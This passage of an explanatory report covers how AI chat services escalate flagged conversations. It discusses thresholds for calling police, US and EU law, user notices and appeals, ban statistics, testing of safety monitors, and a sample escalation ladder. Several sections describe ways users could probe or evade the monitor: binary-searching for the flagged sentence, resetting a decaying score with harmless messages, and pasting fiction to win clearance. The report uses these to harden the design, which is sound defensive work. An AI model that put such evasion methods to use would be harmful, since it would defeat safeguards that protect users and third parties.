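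The exception covers disclosures to American government agencies. That may be why the report about the Brazilian farmer went through the FBI, though OpenAI's promise to Canada suggests the company believes it can lawfully contact foreign police directly. Lawyers also disagree about how well a law written for email applies to a chatbot, where the company runs the other side of the conversation. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) criticises the lack of outside oversight, since the law sets no specific safety standard and lets the company choose its own threshold.

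The police can use the same exception to ask for data in an emergency. OpenAI received ten such requests in the second half of 2025 and 28 in the first half of 2026. It disclosed data in response to one of the first ten, so it doesn't hand over chats whenever the police call something an emergency. The totals don't show whether the other nine requests were weak or concerned accounts OpenAI couldn't find.

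Two states, New York and California, have laws on how companion chatbots (roughly, chatbots that can keep up a personal relationship with a user) respond to a crisis. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's SB 243, which has applied since January 2026, also requires a protocol, and operators must publish it. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

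Neither law requires a company to tell a relative or the police. From July 2027 California will also require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These reports will show how often the notices appeared, but not whether anyone called. A company could meet the requirement by showing a helpline number after every sad message, even if users had stopped noticing it.

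### How low the threshold for the police should be

Tumbler Ridge is the obvious argument for a lower threshold, since a needless police visit is a much smaller harm than the deaths of children. The Florida and Brazil cases also show that a report can prompt the police to protect someone who knew nothing about the messages. Nobody can know what Zhou or the farmer would have done without the reports.

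A visit from armed officers can be fatal. The Washington Post, which has tracked fatal police shootings in the United States since 2015, found signs of mental illness in about a fifth of the people killed. In 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, responded to a hoax call about a hostage and killed an unarmed man, Andrew Finch, at his front door. Someone with access to another person's chat account could type a threat and bring officers to that person's home, so reviewers need to consider who wrote the messages.

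A lower threshold may also lead people to hide what they are thinking, as Huxiu warns. The best evidence comes from therapy. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared US states as they adopted different versions of the Tarasoff rule and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by 5%. Patients may have kept quiet about violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The estimate is uncertain because states differ in many other ways, but it is a good reason not to assume more warnings mean fewer deaths.

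The right threshold also depends on what the police do with a report. Suppose that sending armed officers does 40 units of harm if the person is harmless and 400 units of good if they are planning an attack. By the earlier rule, the threshold is 40/440, or about 9%. Suppose that having a threat-assessment specialist check records and speak to the family first does only 4 units of harm and 300 units of good. The threshold for that response is 1.3%. Compared with the specialist, sending officers straight away does 36 more units of harm if the person is harmless and 100 more units of good if they are planning an attack, so it is better only when the probability of an attack plan is above 26%.

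A company can therefore report a user on weaker evidence where the police have such specialists than where every report brings a patrol car. It doesn't control how the police respond, but it can influence them with a useful referral, which would include both sides of the conversation, what the reviewer doesn't know, such as whether the user owns a weapon, and an honest estimate of how likely the threat is to be real. An officer who reads "perhaps one in ten" will probably approach the door differently from one who reads only that an AI company has reported a planned shooting.

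## Notice, appeal and testing of the whole design

When a company sends officers to check on someone and they find nothing, the company still has a record of that person. Every response on an escalation ladder will sometimes affect the wrong person, who then needs to know what happened, contest it and get back to normal use. The service also has to find out how often these errors happen, preferably before they harm anyone.

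### What a notice should tell the user

A good notice tells the user what the service has done, how long that will last, which rule it applied, whether software or a person decided, and how to appeal. For mild responses such as fallback, it should also point to the passage that caused the flag, because hiding the passage barely slows an attacker. If one sentence in a 16-sentence message triggers the fallback, an attacker can find it in four attempts by sending half of the remaining sentences each time. An honest user, who isn't probing the monitor, may never guess that an attached paper was the cause.

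Account closures are different, because the attacker may lose an account with each attempt. A closure notice can include the rule, the date and the general subject, and the person handling the appeal can ask about the exact passage.

A notice should never include the monitor's score or threshold, because an attacker could learn from them how close they came. It also shouldn't name anyone who reported the user. Jane Doe reported the man stalking her, and naming her could have put her in more danger. If the service has told the police about a threat, it may have to delay the notice until the threatened person is safe. When a user is in distress, they should hear about an alert before a relative does, as happens with ChatGPT's trusted contacts.

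### An appeal to somebody new

Someone other than the original reviewer should decide an appeal, and should form a view before reading the first reviewer's reasons. If software made the original decision, a person should decide the appeal, because running the same classifier again would repeat any mistake.

OpenAI accepts appeals by email or through its support service. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) cautiously states that the company "may notify" users of its reasons and "may reassess" a decision. It also warns that misusing the complaints process can lead to further action.

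Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users to log in to reach an appeal form. They can also export their data there, although Anthropic may restrict this after some violations. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused for unusual activity can request a review, and anyone who gets a warning can contest it by email. Neither company sets a deadline or promises a different reviewer in its appeal instructions.

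An appeal can also end too quickly. In *My account was permanently deactivated after a single blocked search*, a user on OpenAI's forum describes searching for the word "movie" with the name of a man known for filming child abuse. The user says they wanted to understand the legal case, but someone looking for the footage could have typed the same words. ChatGPT refused, and the next day OpenAI closed the account, which also owned a workspace that colleagues used. OpenAI allegedly rejected a brief appeal within minutes and ruled out another, but its support service kept advising the user to appeal. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, but if it is accurate, the user had only one chance to explain an ambiguous search and didn't know it. An appeal form should warn users if they get only one appeal, and new information should always be grounds for another.

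Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals. The table combines those in Anthropic (2025) with those in the January and July updates (both Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

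Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, handled appeals more carefully, or reversed one large batch of wrongful bans. The totals leave out mistakes that nobody appealed. If 1% of the 11 million account holders who didn't appeal were wrongly banned, that would be 110,000 people, more than twice as many as won their appeals.

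### The way back down

Most restrictions should end without an appeal once the evidence behind them is out of date. A decaying score can do this, but it needs separate thresholds for starting and ending a restriction. In the earlier example, where the sum shrinks by a tenth at each turn, three flags in a row bring it to 2.71. If fallback starts at 2.5 and ends as soon as the sum drops below 2.5, an attacker can get the stronger model back with one harmless message, such as "thank you", which lowers the sum to 2.44. If fallback ends at 1 instead, the user needs ten turns without a flag.

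An attacker can type ten harmless messages too, so the more serious restrictions should last for a set number of hours or days.

Flags that a reviewer has cleared should stop counting toward the sum. If the reviewer finds a novelist's three flags harmless but the service leaves them in, the next flag brings the sum to 3.44 and the restriction returns. The service should still keep the reviewer's decision on file, in case a later report makes the old flags important again, as in the stalking suit.

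### Verified access

Appeals are a poor remedy for someone whose work triggers the monitor every day. Anthropic lets such people establish who they are in advance. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers security professionals three levels of access:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
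| Red Team | Authorised attacks on computer systems, to test them | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | The same for critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 people | None. Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

More dangerous kinds of access require more evidence. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and a description of the work, while a testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs something like an industry accreditation. While an organisation waits for a decision on a higher level, it gets a lower one if it qualifies for it. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access for violations, and it prohibits some activities, such as extortion, at every level. Members usually have to let Anthropic retain their data, so they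 give up some privacy in return for fewer interruptions.

Approved firms still get false alarms. In a letter to one such firm, reproduced by Fintable (2026), Anthropic includes a form for reporting them and promises that a team will "review the specific block". This is a better appeal than most users get, because the team reviews one decision about one known piece of text.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified organisations access to its most capable models for internal research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and it takes their biosafety and security controls into account. A student or a retired toxicologist working alone doesn't fit either programme. Verification also wouldn't help people with no credential to show, such as a crime writer or the recruiter who pasted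 in résumés from the hacking trade, so they depend on reviewers to clear flags properly.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some services to adopt some of these arrangements. The version published by the Council of the EU (2022) adds duties for hosting services, which store what users provide, and further duties for online platforms, which also distribute it to the public.

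| Duty | Services it binds | Does it cover private chats? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain in the terms of use how moderation works, including the role of algorithms and human review | All intermediary services, including search engines | It covers ChatGPT's search. The rest is unsettled |
| Report yearly on moderation, including the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools | The same, except small companies | As above |
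| Give specific reasons for a suspension, including any use of automation and the ways to contest it | Hosting services | Unsettled |
| Take complaints free of charge for at least six months, and not decide them by software alone | Online platforms | Probably not |
| Cooperate with an independent dispute body if the user goes to one | Online platforms | Probably not |
| Suspend people who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, after a warning | Online platforms | Probably not |

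The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and gives it until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, such as assessing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being. Reddit and Roblox were designated as very large platforms because their users spread content to the public, which doesn't happen in a private chat.

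The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. That is four times the 45 million needed for designation. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say it is an open question whether the chat function will ever be designated separately. They see a case for treating it as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Even then, a risk assessment would not give a banned user the right to an explanation or an appeal.

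OpenAI offers a form for reporting illegal content and cites the article of the act that requires one. That article applies to hosting services, so OpenAI seems to accept that at least part of its service is hosting. If private chats also count as hosting, OpenAI would have to give European users reasons for a suspension. Its policy says only that it may do so. It would also have to inform the police promptly of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life, including one that is only "likely to take place". OpenAI's own test for contacting the police is narrower, because it requires an imminent and credible risk.

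Anthropic has fewer duties under the act for Claude. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of Claude's website, and Anthropic put its EU users well below 45 million for the six months to October 2025. Anthropic promises, on a help page about reporting and removing content, to give a warning before suspension. But its general rules on bans contain no such guarantee, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

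Designers can adopt these duties even if they aren't bound by them. The rule on repeated misuse is especially useful because it requires a platform to consider the number of violations, their share of everything the person posted, how serious they were and, where possible, the person's intention. A service that followed it would treat three flags in 2,000 messages differently from three flags in ten. But a low share should not be reassuring when the flags are for distress. Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT grew about as fast as his flags did, so the share stayed about the same even as the flags increased.

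### Testing the ladder

Designers can start by replaying stored conversations through the new ladder one message at a time, so that each decision uses only what the service knew at that point. The most useful conversations come from closed cases with a known outcome, bans overturned on appeal, and cases that fell just short of the old threshold. Anthropic ran a narrower check on Fable 5's revised biology classifier before releasing it.

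Replay can show that the new ladder would have acted at turn 12 instead of turn 40, but not whether acting then would have helped, because the user would have written something different from turn 13 onwards.

Next, the service can run the ladder silently on live conversations, recording what it would have done without doing it. This checks the designers' estimate of how many conversations will go to review. At the invented service, designers who assumed that flags were independent would have expected the three-flag rule to send about 930 conversations a day to review, enough work for 26 reviewers. The silent run would have recorded about 8,860, because the crime writers' conversations are flagged repeatedly. Only restrictions can be tested this way, because the service has to respond if the silent ladder finds someone who seems to have taken an overdose.

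#### Staged cases

A staged case tests whether the steps connect. Staff write a conversation on a test account and pass the ladder only if a person opens the case before the deadline and takes the right action. For a teenager's account, the test should continue until an alert arrives on the test "parent's" phone. Some cases should start at three in the morning, and some should be in languages the monitor handles badly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate ran an outside version of this test when it sent OpenAI 20 reports and got one reply.

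A few successful tests are weak evidence that cases reliably reach a person. If all of 30 staged cases do, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 successes in a row, or ten a day for a month.

#### Looking for misses

To find out what the monitor misses, people have to read some conversations that never reached review. Random sampling works poorly when harm is rare. At the invented service, the three-flag rule misses 206 harmful conversations a day among some 991,000 that don't go to review, or about one in 4,800. A team reading 200 of these a day at random would find a harmful one about every 24 days. Among conversations with exactly two flags, about one in 42 is harmful, so 200 of those would contain about five.

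Sampling near the threshold won't find conversations that raise no flags. A second monitor that works differently can catch some of them, and the overlap between the two gives an estimate of how many both miss. Suppose one monitor finds 800 harmful conversations, the other finds 600, and 500 appear on both lists. Together they have found 900. The second monitor caught 500 of the first one's 800, or 62.5%. If it catches the same share of all harmful conversations, there are 960 in total, and both monitors missed 60. The real number is probably higher, because both monitors are likely to miss a well-disguised conversation.

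Reading chats that raised little or no suspicion is harder to justify than reading flagged ones. The service should keep the samples small, disclose the practice, and give these chats the same privacy protections as flagged ones.

### Measuring it in service

Five measures cover most of what can go wrong after launch.

**The share of flags with a recorded response** has a target of 100%. A decision to do nothing counts as a response if the record gives a reason. Checking the share requires no judgement about who is dangerous. If the Raines' lawyers are right, the share for Adam's 377 flags would have been close to zero. A company could cheat by having software mark every flag as dismissed, so somebody should read a sample of the reasons.

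The service should measure response time from the first flag, even if the case enters the review queue later, and should include open cases. If reviewers close 90 cases in an hour each and leave ten unread for a week, the average for closed cases is still one hour. The service should also report the slowest cases at each level of urgency, since those are the most likely to end badly.

For each response, precision should be above that response's threshold, but an average can hide cases that fall below it. Suppose the service ends 100 chats, 60 of them with an 80% chance of being harmful and 40 with a 20% chance. Overall precision is 56%, above the 47% at which ending a chat became better than fallback, but the service should not have ended those 40 because 20% is below the threshold. It therefore has to check the cases just above the threshold separately.

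The service calculates the **appeal reversal rate** for each response and each language by dividing the number of decisions it reversed on appeal by the number of appeals it decided. To interpret this rate, it also needs fresh reviews of decisions that nobody appealed. Reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen bans would measure an error rate of about 1% to within 0.6 percentage points.

**Harm after the last step taken** counts people who died, were hurt or hurt someone else after the service had finished responding. It should include people whose flags a reviewer dismissed. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would count, because OpenAI's last step before it was a ban. The figure will always be too low, since a company learns of such harm mainly from families, police, lawsuits and the news. It is mainly useful for choosing cases to replay.

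### A complete ladder

The table sets out one possible ladder for the invented service. The triggers follow from the evidence and the invented costs in earlier sections, but the time limits are judgements that should be adjusted after testing. The owner is the person accountable if a step fails.

| Step | | Misuse | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Careful reply** | Trigger | One flag | One flag |
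| | Response | The model withholds dangerous detail and may ask about the purpose | The model asks whether the person is safe and shows a crisis line |
| | Time limit | At once, for one reply | At once, until the person has answered |
| | Owner | Misuse policy lead | Clinical lead |
| | Way back | Automatic at the next unflagged message | The person can change the subject. The crisis line stays easy to find |
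| **2. Change of model** | Trigger | Three separate flagged requests within 20 turns | Flags on several days, or a rising number |
| | Response | Fallback, with a notice, while software looks for a second signal | A model tested on distress, with a note about earlier messages and an offer to connect a counsellor |
| | Time limit | 24 hours at most | 30 days after the last flag |
| | Owner | Engineer on duty | Clinical lead |
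| | Way back | Ends early if there is no second signal | The note expires. The user can see and correct it |
| **3. Human review** | Trigger | A second signal, such as a real person's name and workplace, or an outside report | A plan, a method within reach, or no improvement after step 2 |
| | Response | A trained reviewer reads the case. Fallback continues | A clinician reads the case. The chat stays open |
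| | Time limit | One hour if someone may be in danger soon, otherwise 24 hours | 15 minutes if the danger may be immediate, otherwise one hour |
| | Owner | Review team lead | Clinician on call |
| | Way back | Dismissal ends the fallback, and the cleared flags stop counting | The clinician returns the case to step 1 or 2 |
| **4. Account or contact** | Trigger | Two reviewers think misuse more likely than not | The clinician believes the person is in serious danger |
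| | Response | A seven-day pause. Closure at the third confirmed violation, or at once for the gravest | An alert to a parent or trusted contact that gives the urgency, unless that person may be the cause |
| | Time limit | Appeals decided in two days | 15 minutes after the clinician's decision |
| | Owner | Enforcement lead | Clinician on call |
| | Way back | The pause ends by itself, strikes expire after six months, and a new reviewer hears appeals | Nobody can recall an alert. The clinician tells the user what it said and follows up the next day |
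| **5. Authorities** | Trigger | Two reviewers find a threat to someone credible | A life is in immediate danger and nobody else can reach the person in time |
| | Response | A report to police threat specialists, with both sides of the chat | A call for an ambulance |
| | Time limit | One hour after the decision | At once |
| | Owner | Head of safety, whom other executives can't overrule | Clinician on call |
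| | Way back | The service corrects a mistaken report in writing | The same, and no strike |

A case can enter at any step. If a conversation raises concerns about both misuse and distress, the misuse column determines what the model withholds, and the distress column determines whether the chat stays open. If a reviewer misses the deadline for a possible emergency, the case goes to whoever is on call.

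#### The persistent misuser

A man wants to break into his former business partner's email. The monitor flags his first request, and the model declines but offers to help him recover their shared records legally. He rewords the request four times, but the rewordings all count as the same request. By turn 11 he has also asked for a fake login page and for ways to get past security questions. That makes three separate requests, so a weaker model takes over and he gets a notice giving the reason.

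He then gives the partner's full name and employer to make the login page more convincing. Software treats this as a second signal and sends the case to review. Two reviewers confirm the violation the same day, and the service pauses his account for a week. The notice includes the rule and the subject but omits the fact that the name mattered.

After the pause he tries again in a new chat, but his record carries over. The service pauses him again and, after a third attempt, closes his account. He appeals, claiming to be a security tester. A reviewer who hasn't seen the case before asks for proof that the partner authorised a test, gets none and upholds the closure. He can still open an account elsewhere, so the partner's main protection was that no model had given him a working method.

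#### The novelist

A crime writer is drafting a murder in an office car park. The monitor flags three of her requests during the first chapter, and a weaker model takes over. Software finds no real person's name and workplace, so the service switches her back to the original model within minutes.

In chapter five she sets a scene at a real company and gives the victim an employee's name. This is a second signal, so the case goes to a reviewer. The reviewer sees four chapters of a novel, dismisses the case the same day and records the reason. About 400 harmless conversations a day would reach a reviewer at the invented service.

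The dismissal covers the writer's existing flags and similar scenes in the same manuscript. It doesn't cover a request for a poison dose that would really work, or questions about where the real employee parks. Without those limits, an attacker could get permanent clearance by pasting in a few chapters of fiction. The writer has lost a few minutes with the better model and part of a day waiting for the reviewer, and a stranger has read her draft.

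#### The teenager in danger

A 16-year-old boy uses the chatbot for homework, on an account linked to his parents'. One evening he writes that he can't see the point of anything. The chatbot asks whether he is thinking about suicide and gives him a crisis line number. He says no and goes back to his essay.

Over the next three weeks the flags become more frequent. At step 2, a model tested on conversations about distress takes over, with a short note about what he has said before. It asks what puts him off calling a crisis line and offers to open a text chat with a counsellor. He declines both times.

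Then he uploads a photograph of a rope, without comment. The picture might raise no flag if scored alone, but the monitor scores it together with the note and sends the case to the clinician on call, who opens it eight minutes later. The summary quotes the boy's earlier message that his father hits him, so the clinician alerts only his mother and tells her to go to her son now. The model tells the boy that his mother is coming and keeps talking with him. If she hadn't answered, the clinician would have called an ambulance.

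Even eight minutes can be too long, so much of his protection has to come from the weeks at steps 1 and 2. The ladder also relies on the linked account, because without one the service would have no parent to alert. It could still keep the conversation open, offer the counsellor again and, if it could find out where he was, call an ambulance.
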